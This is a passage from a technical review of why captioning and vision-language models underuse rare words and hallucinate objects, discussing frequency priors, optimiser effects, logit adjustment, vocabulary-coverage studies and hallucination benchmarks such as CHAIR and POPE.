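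Adam brings a problem of its own. Its rescaling is strongest just after a large update, so it damps the rare upward steps and lets the many small downward steps through. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proves for a simplified model that plain gradient descent settles at a word's true frequency, while RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, settles below it. The shortfall depends on

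$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

where $q$ is the word's frequency, $B$ the number of words per training batch and $\beta_2$ a setting for how long the optimiser remembers past updates. If the word turns up at regular intervals, its probability settles at about $\kappa / (2(e^{\kappa/2}-1))$ of its true frequency.

For "statue" in Flickr8k, with batches of 1,000 words, the formula gives 99.8% of the true frequency at Adam's default setting of 0.999 and 92% at 0.95. A word with five occurrences, just enough to pass the cut-off, would get 98% and 40%, respectively. This effect therefore probably had little to do with the statue example, though it could matter for much rarer words. In a small artificial language model that Kar trained with Adam at 0.95, the rarest words got on average about a fifteenth of their true frequency. Raising the setting to 0.999 removed nearly all of the shortfall.

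### Can a word be impossible to choose?

The output layer can even make it impossible for some words to come first, whatever the picture. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) treats each word's weights as a point in space. A word scores higher the further its point lies in the direction of the decoder's output vector. If a word's point is inside the cloud formed by the other points, then whichever direction the vector points, some other word's point lies further out and that word scores higher. The paper proves that a word inside the cloud can never be the most probable one (leaving aside a small constant that many models add to each word's score), so greedy decoding would never write it.

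They expected this to affect infrequent words especially, since these often have small weights and so lie near the centre. In their smallest language model, with 50 numbers per word, even the 500 interior words with the highest maximum probabilities averaged only 0.004%, against 44% for words on the outside. In their best model, with 200 numbers per word, the figures were 40% and 97%, so the effect weakens in larger spaces.

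Few models in practical use have unreachable words, meaning words that can never be the most probable choice, whatever the input. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, devised an exact test for such words and applied it to 150 public language and translation models. Only 13 had any, and these were rare, noisy vocabulary entries. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports none in two further models. *Show and Tell* uses vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of a few thousand words, so unreachable words are unlikely to explain its omissions.

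Rare words don't always have small weights either. Menon and colleagues trained the same image classifier with two optimisers. With gradient descent plus momentum, more frequent classes had larger weights, but with Adam, weight size was unrelated to frequency or larger for rare classes. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), early in the training of the language model OLMo-1B, output weights are larger for more frequent words up to about 10,000 occurrences, then smaller beyond that. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) finds practically no correlation between weight size and word frequency (0.03).

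### Subtracting the prior

If the prior is what keeps "statue" out, one remedy is to take it out again. In a classifier, the probability of class $y$ for picture $x$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. Dividing by the class frequency leaves the evidence alone:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} \propto P(x \mid y)$$

The class with the highest value on the left is also the class with the highest logarithm, and the logarithm of a quotient is a difference. With $s_y(x)$ as the network's score for the class before softmax (its logit), the rule becomes to choose the class with the highest

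$$s_y(x) - \log P(y)$$

This method is called logit adjustment, and Menon and colleagues apply it either to a finished model or during training, by building the class frequencies into the loss. They multiply the log prior by a factor $\tau$, because a network's probabilities are often too extreme or not extreme enough. Adjusting a finished model cut the error from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-LT, a photo collection with deliberately skewed class sizes, and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs.

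These figures are balanced errors, in which each class's error rate counts equally, however few pictures it has. Whether the adjustment is right depends on the measure. Suppose there are 100,000 photographs of men and 1,000 of statues, the same 100 to 1 ratio as before. Half of the statues and 2.5% of the men look like the ambiguous grey figure, so the evidence is again 20 to 1 for a statue, and the model names all the other pictures correctly. There are then 500 ambiguous statues and 2,500 ambiguous men.

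| | Prior kept: ambiguous pictures become "man" | Prior subtracted: ambiguous pictures become "statue" |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures misnamed | 500 | 2,500 |
| Statues misnamed | 50% | 0% |
| Men misnamed | 0% | 2.5% |
| Balanced error | 25% | 1.25% |

Subtracting the prior produces five times as many mistakes but cuts the balanced error to a twentieth. Keeping the prior gives the fewest possible mistakes, and subtracting it gives the lowest possible balanced error.

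Keeping the prior makes sense when the pictures in use resemble the training pictures and all mistakes are equally bad. A blurred brown animal on a farm is probably a cow. The prior should change when the pictures in use have a different mix. In a sculpture museum where statues and visitors are equally common, the same evidence gives "statue" a probability of 95%, and a model with the Flickr prior would be wrong most of the time. The correction is to replace the old prior with one that matches the new mix, which need not be uniform. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes a method called LADE that does this with the class frequencies of the test set. The best word also depends on how bad each mistake is. If the odds of a statue are 1 to 5, writing "statue" makes sense when missing a statue is more than five times as bad as naming one that isn't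 there.

Overcorrecting for class frequency is easy. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) adds a second correction to logit adjustment by showing the model rare classes more often during training. On a skewed version of the image dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 26.1% to 31.4%, but accuracy on frequent classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell. Class counts may also be the wrong thing to subtract, since a trained network's actual bias need not match them. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead bases the correction on the model's own average prediction for each class, which improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve comparisons.

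Correcting for word frequency is harder in captions. Subtracting the log frequency of each word would penalise "a" and "of" at every step, whether or not the grammar needs them. Subtracting the full log of $P(w \mid c)$ would remove the prior that makes the sentence grammatical. It would also leave "sits" and "sitting" tied, so small errors in the weights would determine which one the model chose. Subtracting only part of the log prior is a compromise, and mutual-information re-ranking of captions takes a similar approach. In the statue example, subtracting a little over a third of the log prior is enough to make "statue" win, but the same correction would also apply to every other word in the sentence.

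### What the theory assumes and what it predicts

The worked example assumed that the model has learned what statues look like as well as it has learned what men look like, which is doubtful for a word with 48 mentions. Logit adjustment similarly assumes that the pictures of a class look the same in training and in use. But *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few training examples may not represent a rare class well.

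Text-only language models have the same weakness. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small language models on word meaning, using pairs of sentences in which one word is swapped for another, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sleeping on the mat". Both words in a pair had about the same frequency in the training text, so the prior barely favored either one. Accuracy was still about 30 points lower for rare words than for frequent ones. A rare word can therefore be at a disadvantage both because its prior is low and because the evidence for it is weak.

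Some predictions follow from competition between words alone. Whether a word appears in captions should depend more on how common it is relative to its main competitor than on its total count. Frequent words with a popular synonym should therefore disappear, while some rare words with no competitor should still appear. Mistakes should also mostly go one way, with models calling statues men much more often than they call men statues. Other predictions depend on whether the model has good evidence that the prior outweighs, or has little evidence.

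| Test | Good evidence, outweighed by the prior | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the probability of "statue" when the model writes "man" | Much higher for pictures of statues than for pictures of men | About the same for both |
| Sample captions instead of taking the most probable one | "Statue" appears mostly for statues | "Statue" appears for all sorts of pictures |
| Blur or hide the picture | Common names become more frequent | Little change |
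| Subtract part of the prior | Many more statues named, a few men misnamed | Rare words appear in the wrong captions |
| Train on far more captions with the same mix of words | Little change | Better naming |

Adding photographs and captions of statues alone should help in either case, because it both raises the prior and improves the evidence. Such an experiment can show that frequency matters, but not whether it works through the prior or the evidence.

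## Counting the words that generated captions never use

If common words displace less common ones at every step, a model's captions for thousands of pictures should use only a small part of its vocabulary. Tan and Chan report a share of around 10% for their own models, and counts over more systems and far more pictures are mostly similar. Researchers first noticed the problem when captioning models kept writing the same sentence for different pictures.

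### The same sentence for many pictures

Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, compared several ways of captioning 20,244 MS COCO photographs with the same pretrained image network. One was a recurrent network much like *Show and Tell*. Another detected words likely to appear in a caption, searched for probable sentences containing them, and re-ranked those sentences by how well they matched the picture. A third reused existing captions instead of writing new ones. It found the 90 training photographs most similar to the new one, pooled their captions, and returned the caption that overlapped most with the others.

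| Method | Distinct captions per 100 pictures | Captions already in the training data | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Word detector and sentence search | 47.0 | 30.0% | 25.7 |
| Recurrent network | 33.1 | 60.3% | 25.7 |
| Copying a training caption | 36.6 | 100% | 26.0 |

Copying scored slightly higher on BLEU than the word detector or the recurrent network, although a combination of those two reached 27.3. Copying may even have outscored people. Chen and colleagues collected an extra human caption for each MS COCO test photograph, and these captions scored only 21.7 on BLEU-4 against five others. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ. But human judges rated only 27.6% of the copied captions at least as good as a person's, compared with 29.0% for the recurrent network and 34.0% for the word detector.

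Devlin and colleagues suggested two causes. The systems fall back on stock descriptions that suit many pictures, such as "a close up of a plate of food", and the dataset, built around 80 object categories, may lack variety. The second cause has some support. On the 20% of test photographs least like the training ones, the word detector scored 20.9 and copying scored 18.4. On the 20% most like them, copying scored higher, at 33.2 to the word detector's 29.9.

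Decoding also contributes to the limited vocabulary of generated captions. Vinyals and colleagues found that most of their model's top-ranked captions appeared in the training data, but about half of the 15 best candidates for each picture were new and had similar BLEU scores.

Later systems also repeated captions from their training data. For *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) asked researchers who had published captioning systems in 2016 and 2017 for their captions of the MS COCO validation photographs, and received nine sets. Six of the systems reproduced a training caption for 40% to 61% of the pictures. A version of *Show and Tell* did so for only 9.5%, although its developers had reported 80%. The two groups may have matched sentences differently or used different versions of the model.

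### Nine systems and their vocabularies

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also counted words, because counting repeated sentences can't show which words are missing. Seven of the nine systems learned only to give high probability to human captions. The other two added adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish human captions from generated ones and the captioning model learns to fool it. Dai and colleagues built one of these, and Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the other in *Speaking the Same Language* (2017).

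| Captions for the same pictures | Distinct words | Distinct words per 1,000 words of text | Coverage | Recall of words that all five people used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven systems without adversarial training | 598 to 1,334 | 140 to 220 | 5% to 10% | 66% to 80% |
| Adversarial system, Dai and colleagues | 1,922 | 230 | 15% | 76% |
| Adversarial system, Shetty and colleagues | 2,611 | 240 | 20% | 71% |
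| People, one caption per picture | about 9,200 | 320 | not measured | not measured |

The human figure is the average of five counts, each using one caption per picture, the same number as the systems wrote. People used between 3.5 and 15 times as many distinct words as the systems, but only 1.3 to 2.3 times as many within any 1,000 words of text. Short stretches of text consist mostly of frequent words, which the systems handle fairly well. The gap widens as the number of pictures grows because people keep using words they have not used before.

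Coverage expresses the same gap as a share of what a system could have learned. Let Train be the set of words in the training captions, Eval the set in the human captions for the test pictures, and Gen the set in the system's own captions:

$$\text{Learnable} = \text{Train} \cap \text{Eval} \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{|\text{Gen} \cap \text{Learnable}|}{|\text{Learnable}|}$$

The human validation captions contain 17,557 distinct words, of which 4,356 never occur in the training captions. That leaves about 13,200 words a model could learn. A system that writes one caption per picture shouldn't be expected to use them all, since one human caption per picture covers at most 70%. A frequency cut-off of five, which leaves 8,791 words on MS COCO, would by itself keep coverage below about 67%. The best system reached only 20%, so the cut-off explains little of the shortfall.

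Tanti and colleagues found a similar gap with a different measure. They took the vocabulary left after a frequency cut-off of five and calculated the share that appeared in captions for the test pictures. On MS COCO, people used 35% of that vocabulary, while the four versions of the model used between 5.0% and 7.9%. Tanti and colleagues concluded that a word must occur very often in the training data before a captioning network learns to use it. But word frequency can't be the only factor, because the four versions trained on the same captions and one used over 50% more words than another.

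### How recall falls with frequency

van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted the learnable words by their frequency in the validation captions and split them into tenths. In the most frequent tenth, the systems without adversarial training used about 60% of the words. Their recall dropped sharply in the second tenth and kept falling. Each tenth holds about 1,320 words, so 60% of the first is roughly 800, while these seven systems used 967 distinct words on average. About four fifths of the distinct words in a typical system's captions therefore came from the top tenth.

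The adversarial systems used almost 90% of the most frequent tenth of words. Dai and colleagues' system stayed ahead of the others only through the most frequent 20% of words, and Shetty and colleagues' system only through the most frequent 60%. Van Miltenburg and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds mostly frequent words, whereas Shetty and colleagues had reported that their gains were spread evenly across word frequencies.

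Much of the disagreement seems to be about where the head of the frequency list ends. Raising recall in the top tenth from 60% to 90% adds about 400 words, but Shetty and colleagues' system used about 1,640 more words than the average system without adversarial training. About three quarters of its extra words must therefore come from below the top tenth, which is hard to call the head. Both groups' results are compatible with a gain that reaches well down the list but stops before the rarest 40% of words, where neither adversarial system did better than the rest.

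Coverage gives a system credit for using a word once, anywhere, even in the wrong caption. Local recall checks whether the words suit the picture. For each picture $I$, it takes the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the five human captions and gives each word an importance $k$, the number of captions that contain it. Local recall at $k$ is then

$$\text{Recall}_k = \frac{1}{|\text{Val}|}\sum_{I \in \text{Val}} \frac{|\{w \in \text{Recalled}_I : \text{Importance}(w, I) = k\}|}{|\{w \in \text{Local}_I : \text{Importance}(w, I) = k\}|}$$

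where Val is the set of validation pictures, $\text{Local}_I$ the words people used for the picture and $\text{Recalled}_I$ those that the system used too. Suppose all five people write "dog", three write "frisbee" and one writes "meadow". The caption "a dog in a meadow" then scores 1 at $k = 5$, 0 at $k = 3$ and 1 at $k = 1$.

Recall ranged from 66% to 80% for words that all five people used, and was low for words that only one person used. On the words all five people used, the adversarial systems had no advantage, and a larger vocabulary did not improve recall. Shetty and colleagues' system had the largest vocabulary of the nine but ranked sixth, while the system with the best recall used 1,334 distinct words.

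### The words that every system left out

None of the nine systems ever wrote the following words, although people used them for the validation pictures. They are the most frequent such words in the training captions: "'s", "elderly", "toast", "we", "whole", "laughing", "displays", "meadow", "located", "ham", "nicely", "n't", "almost", "more" and "picking". Ranking all the words the systems missed by validation frequency instead brings in "thrown", "driver", "mat", "heading", "amongst" and "simple".

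van Miltenburg and colleagues explain some of these by what a picture can show. The possessive "'s" expresses an abstract relation that changes from scene to scene, and "n't" usually means that the picture departs from what the writer expected. "Thrown" refers to something that happened before the photograph. They leave open why "elderly" and "toast" are missing, since both are visible. The text processing may also explain "'s" and "n't": captioning researchers often strip punctuation before training, and a model that has only ever seen "mans" cannot write "'s".

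Competition is a reasonable guess for the two visible words. "Old" could replace "elderly", and "bread" or "sandwich" could replace "toast".

"Elderly" is second on the list with only 253 training occurrences, and "toast" is third with 237. So apart from "'s", every validation word more frequent than "elderly" in training appeared in the captions of at least one of the nine systems. In Tan and Chan's lists, by contrast, a single model could skip words with more than 10,000 occurrences. Individual systems leave out quite frequent words, but not all the same ones, so the omissions must depend on details of each system as well as on the word counts they share.

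A second set of lists covers words that all five people used for a picture and the systems missed. By number of misses, "man", "dog" and "woman" come first, mainly because the words are so common that even a low error rate produces many misses. (For "man" and "woman", van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that the systems may have trouble telling people's gender from the picture.) To correct for this, they also rank words by the share of occasions on which the systems missed them:

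$$\text{MissRatio}(w) = \frac{\text{missed}(w)}{\text{missed}(w) + \text{recalled}(w)}$$

"Pillow", "kitten", "flag", "turkey" and "milk" then lead the ranking, though some of them occur only a few times. With a minimum of ten occurrences, the top five are "door", "paper", "van", "pink" and "head". These are ordinary words. One weakness of the method is that it counts a caption that says "cat" as a miss for "kitten".

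### Have current models closed the gap?

Current vision-language models write far more text per picture. *CapProbe* (2026) tests captions by asking many detailed questions about a scene and checking whether the caption alone contains an answer. Captions by GPT-4o, which averaged 173 tokens, answered 36% of the questions. GPT-5.5 reached 51% with 222 tokens, the largest Qwen3-VL model 63% with 447, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%. For the GPT and Qwen models, about 93% or 94% of the answers were correct. Current captions mention much more of the scene than an 11-word MS COCO caption can, but the test measures content rather than vocabulary, and a caption can answer many questions in plain words.

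In other respects the models still write something close to the average human caption. *CaptionSmiths* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to standard training and presents a model with a separate control for how rare its words are. *VEGAS* (2026) compared captions by meaning. For each of 332 video clips, it placed several human captions and captions by Gemini in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Two people's captions were on average 1.53 units apart, and Gemini's lay 0.48 from the centre of the human ones. If the human captions spread out evenly around that centre, a typical one lies about 1.1 from it, more than twice as far as Gemini's.

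Counts of words in generated text point the same way, though none of them comes from photographs with matched human captions:

- *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) found a less varied vocabulary in generated German picture stories than in children's, and many of the children's words never appeared.
- *CaTS-Bench* (2025) compared generated descriptions of data charted over time with versions that people had rewritten. The rewritten ones were more varied in single words and in word sequences of every length tested.
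- *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that people used about twice as many different dictionary entries as any single language model. But a sample drawn from all the models' text together was more varied than the human text.

The last result resembles the one for the nine captioning systems, which each had a narrow vocabulary but only partly overlapped in the words they omitted. Models do not always use fewer terms than people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models converge on 21 common colour terms, while studies of people found 11 basic categories.

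Machine-written captions now also serve as training data, which could widen or narrow the vocabulary of later models. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) replaced the web captions of a very large dataset with generated ones and reports a "considerably richer vocabulary", because the new captions hold 82.86% of the combined word collection. That figure probably measures caption length, since the new captions average 49.43 tokens and the old ones 10.22, and 49.43 / (49.43 + 10.22) is 82.87%. The share would be almost the same if the generated captions used only a few hundred different words.

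Other counts have similar problems. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) reports more distinct nouns than in other machine-captioned datasets, but those datasets are smaller, by a factor of ten or a hundred in two cases, and larger collections contain more distinct words. *Multimodal Data Augmentation for Image Captioning using Diffusion Models* (2023) used a paraphrasing model to raise the number of distinct words in the MS COCO training captions from 9,486 to 19,952. However, the number of captions also rose more than fourfold, and a trained model does not necessarily use every word in its training data. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) used a language model to rewrite 5,114 medical captions, which raised the number of distinct words from 302 to 729, but the originals came from templates, which produce very repetitive text.

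Mixing original and generated captions may be the safest approach for training data. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) measured variety by counting distinct three-word sequences, and found that filtering out web captions that match their images poorly removes much of it. Keeping the well-matched captions and generating new ones for the discarded images restored some of that variety.

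The gap in total vocabulary has therefore probably narrowed, mainly because captions have become longer and models can now generate any word, but there is little evidence that it has narrowed for text of equal length. Testing this directly would require repeating the 2018 count on the same photographs, with a current model generating one short caption for each.

### When leaving out a word is a mistake

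Part of the gap may not be a fault. A model of word choice by Chen and colleagues gives a standard for judging omissions. In it, $p$ is the probability that a person uses a word when what it describes is in the picture. Chen and colleagues treat an additional human caption as a prediction and show that the new person reproduces a share $p$ of the word's uses. A captioning model that omits a word with a low $p$, such as "bright", from one caption is doing what most people do.

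This also helps in interpreting local recall. If each person independently uses a word with probability $p$, all five use it with probability $p^5$, which is 59% for $p = 0.9$ but only 3% for $p = 0.5$. The words that all five people used are therefore mostly ones that a sixth person would use too, so missing 20% to 34% of them is a shortfall. A word that only one of the five used may have a $p$ of about 0.2, so a sixth person would usually omit it as well, and low recall at $k = 1$ is not evidence against a model.

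A model that uses greedy decoding may leave a rare word out of every caption. The omission doesn't make any single caption wrong, but a search of the captions for that word would find nothing.

People's own naming habits complicate the question of what the model writes instead. People prefer to name things at a middle level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level, so they say "dog" rather than "animal" or "beagle". But they call a penguin a penguin, not a bird, and they may switch to "beagle" when several dogs are in view. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020), in *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, asked about 36 people to name each of 25,315 objects outlined in photographs, and got an average of 5.7 different names per object. For one cake, 53% wrote "cake", 19% "food" and 6% "dessert".

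Some of that variety was error. In a follow-up, *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020) had other people check the names and found an average of 2.2 valid names per object. In about 7% of responses, the person had named a different object from the one intended, and in 4% they had mistaken the object for something else. The accuracy of Bottom-Up, an object-naming model, was 27 points lower when only the one name recorded in an older dataset counted as correct than when any valid name did. A scoring method that accepts only one word can therefore count many correct names as errors, and word recall has the same weakness.

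Vision-language models seem to share some of the human preference for basic names, though the evidence is thin. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed two models 28,250 pictures from 565 everyday categories and asked them to name the main subject in as few words as possible. The answer contained the category name in 60% of cases for Llama 3.2 Vision and 52% for Molmo. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, these shares fell to 54% and 49%, which fits human experts' preference for more specific names. But the study did not give people the same prompts, and an answer without the category name could have been more specific, more general or wrong. The expert prompt also used up part of a 30-token limit, which may explain some of the drop.

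Calling a kitten a cat is correct and ordinary, while calling a penguin a bird is correct but unusual. Calling a statue a person is wrong because a statue isn't a kind of person, no matter how many people would use the word for a living figure of the same shape. Bottom-Up also made some mistakes of this sort. It answered "man" for an outlined suit that people called "suit", "jacket" or "tuxedo", and it confused people with their clothes much more often than human namers did.

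## Tests of whether the model fails to see or expects a commoner word

Counting the words in captions can't show whether a model left out "toast" because its image network overlooked the toast or because "sandwich" was more probable. Telling the two causes apart requires a test in which the likely wording doesn't match the picture.

### Stock captions for the wrong picture

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, ran such a test by measuring the probability a model gave to existing sentences. They used UpDown, a 2017 captioning model that works from image regions picked out by an object detector. For each MS COCO validation picture, they compared the human captions with the five sentences repeated most often, word for word, in the training captions. These ranged from "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" (160 times) to "a large long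 train on a steel track" (116 times). They kept a stock sentence only if it named an object that was absent from the picture. For 73% of the pictures, the model gave at least one of these wrong sentences a higher probability than at least one correct human caption.

One picture has the human caption "a boy shows off his arm cast on his skateboard". The model gave it an average log probability of −3.03 per word, or about 5%. The stock sentence "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" scored much higher, although the picture shows no tennis. Both sentences have ten words, so length does not explain the difference. The human caption has several unusual words, such as "shows", "off" and "cast", and each lowers its probability. The tennis caption is wrong mainly at the first "tennis". After that word, the model finds "racquet on a tennis court" very likely, whatever the picture shows.

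The 73% figure comes from a lenient comparison, since one clumsy or oddly worded human caption per picture is enough to produce it. It also doesn't mean the model would write about tennis when captioning the skateboarder, because many other sentences may be more probable than either of these. Wang and colleagues did not compute the probabilities without the picture. A model that failed to notice the cast would also give "cast" a low probability. The test therefore shows that familiar wording can outweigh a correct description, but not how much of the problem is poor vision.

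### Counting objects that are not there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, looked at what models actually write. Their score, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has a version per object and a version per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

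A program matches the caption's words against synonyms for the 80 MS COCO object categories, so "player" counts as a person. It doesn't count the "dog" in "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the picture or if a human caption mentions it. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of captions, and because, among tables, annotators outlined only dining tables, while people also write "table" for coffee tables.

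For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". There is no bench, so one of the three objects is hallucinated, and the caption's CHAIR score is 0.33 per object and 1 per sentence. The caption still scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while another model's accurate "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored only 0.54.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the models they tested contained a hallucinated object. To find out why, they trained two helper models. One received image features like those the captioning models use and predicted which of 80 objects were in the picture. The other, an LSTM, predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For each hallucinated word $w$, image consistency is the probability $P(w \mid I)$ from the first helper, and language consistency is $1/R(w)$,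 where $R(w)$ is the word's rank in the second helper's predictions.

A captioning model described a picture of food as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image helper predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language helper's top prediction for the last word was "fork", which gives a language consistency of 1. The mistake therefore seems to come from the word the model expected next, rather than from what it saw in the picture.

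They then removed components from a version of UpDown one at a time. The full model hallucinated in 10.8% of its captions. This rose to 14.2% without attention, the mechanism that weights different image regions for each word, and to 25.7% without any spatial layout in the image features. The mistakes matched the image helper's in versions that hallucinated less and the language helper's in versions that hallucinated more. All versions learned from the same captions with the same word frequencies, so the change in the image input must account for the difference. This is good evidence that the model relies more on its language prior when the visual evidence is poorer.

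The same shift occurred during training. In the simplest version, early mistakes matched the language helper and later ones matched the image helper, which suggests that a model learns to write fluent sentences before it learns to use the picture.

The consistency scores do not separate the causes completely. The image helper also learned from pictures in which plates usually stand on tables, so a wrong "dining table" can match both helpers. CHAIR is also poor at detecting mistakes like calling a statue a man, because its 80 categories are all common things. If a human caption reads "a statue of a man", the word "man" adds a person to the list of objects present, and a model that writes "a man" passes.

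### Two diagnoses of the same model

Researchers still disagree about the causes in later models. Two 2026 studies of LLaVA-1.5 reach opposite conclusions. Both use questions in the style of POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder alone on the questions the full model had answered wrongly. The encoder, CLIP, is trained to match pictures with text, so they measured how well each picture matched "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was right in 83% of these cases, and they concluded that the language model causes most of the mistakes.

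Their other scores weaken this argument. A precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3% imply that the object was in the picture in about 82% of the cases. Most of LLaVA-1.5's mistakes were therefore failures to report an object that was there, and answering "yes" every time would have done almost as well as the encoder. When LLaVA-1.5 had reported an object that was absent, the encoder was right only about one time in seven.

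Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA-1.5's answer probabilities with those of its language model when given the question without the picture. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones. So when LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly, its probabilities were closer to those the language model produced without the picture. But by the evidence-times-prior formula, either a strong prior or a small contribution from the picture can cause this.

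*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) argues for the second explanation. It measures how closely LLaVA-1.5's representation of a picture matches the text for what the picture shows, and finds a poorer match when the model hallucinates. The two results are compatible, since a weak visual signal would leave more of the decision to the prior. Neither comparison varies the strength of the visual signal or the prior while holding the other fixed, so neither shows which matters more.

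### Rare pairs are different from rare words

Clocks are one of the 80 MS COCO categories, and beaches are common in the photographs, but clocks on beaches are rare. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) shows a picture of a clock on a beach that the UpDown model captioned "a man on a beach with a surfboard". A newer model, AoA (Attention on Attention), described the man as holding a frisbee.

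Co-occurrence counts how often "clock" appears with a particular other thing, while word frequency counts every appearance. A model can therefore pass over a frequent word that is unusual in its context. It can also choose a rare word that fits the context, as happened with "snowboarding" in Tan and Chan's captions. In the formula for the next word, co-occurrence is part of the prior $P(w \mid c)$, because the caption so far changes which words are likely.

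Biten and colleagues picked out the 23.6% of test pictures that contain a pair of objects occurring together fewer than 200 times in the dataset. Both models hallucinated objects in captions for these pictures about two percentage points more often than in captions for the whole test set. Rohrbach and colleagues found a similar increase on a version of MS COCO that other researchers had arranged so that no pair of objects in the test captions appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one model.

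To weaken these associations, Biten and colleagues changed the training captions. A program first removed adjectives, turning "A small black cat is sitting on top of an old table" into a sentence about a cat and a table. It then swapped one object for another, so that "a person is playing with a dog" became "a fork is playing with a dog", while the picture stayed the same. They also gave the model a list of the objects present and made the same swap there, so that the new caption matched part of the model's input. In the most effective version, the program was more likely to swap in objects that rarely appeared with the remaining one, and it updated its counts of which objects appeared together after each swap.

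The table shows the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object. During testing, a separate detector supplied the object list for all rows except the last two, which use the correct list from the annotations.

| Version | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Object list added | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Object list and swapped objects | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Correct object list | 4.5 | 4.4 |
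| Correct object list and swapped objects | 3.6 | 2.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which gives the model better information about what is in the picture. The swaps added 0.5 to 1.7 points. That gain may not be due to co-occurrence alone, because swapping in less common objects also makes their names more frequent. When Biten and colleagues took the list away from UpDown at test time, the version trained on swaps hallucinated in 9.8% of its captions, and the version trained without them did so in 9.2%. Training on the swaps seems to have taught the model to rely on the list without making it any better at using the picture.

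Vision-language models also hallucinate objects that often appear with ones they have already mentioned. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, had two such models describe 2,000 MS COCO pictures. For 20% of LLaVA's hallucinated objects and 16% of mPLUG-Owl's, the description had already mentioned an object that the hallucinated one accompanied more often in training than any other object did. Datta and Sundararaman do not report how many matches to expect by chance. Some may reflect frequency alone, since chairs, for example, are so common that they are probably the object seen most often with many others.

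### Are frequent objects hallucinated more often?

POPE offers a way to distinguish failing to see an object from expecting a more common one. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes the test as asking about absent objects chosen in three ways. "Random" questions pick any absent object, "popular" questions pick from the more frequent half of the categories, and "adversarial" questions pick objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A model that does worse on popular questions than on random ones is probably biased towards frequent objects.

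The evidence for such a bias is mixed. Rohrbach and colleagues found that nearly all their captioning models hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) found that, in two models that describe three-dimensional scans of rooms, an object's hallucination rate closely followed the share of training scenes in which it appears.

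Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, found the opposite. They searched billions of web images for pictures where a vision-language model answers "yes" to "Can you see a [object] in this image?" but a separate object detector finds no such object. To study frequency, they sorted the categories of the image dataset OpenImages by how often they occur and took four groups of 25, from the most to the least common. They found more such pictures for rare objects than for frequent ones in all three models, with an average of 506 per object in the rarest group for PaliGemma.

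For the ptarmigan, a mountain bird and one of the rare objects, models answered "yes" for pictures of mountains without any birds, perhaps partly because several peaks and ridges are called Ptarmigan. Some of the rare-object results may also be mistakes by the detector, which has to recognise the same rare things. In a manual check of pictures for PaliGemma, 5.2% contained the object and another 7.8% were unclear, but these are averages over all objects.

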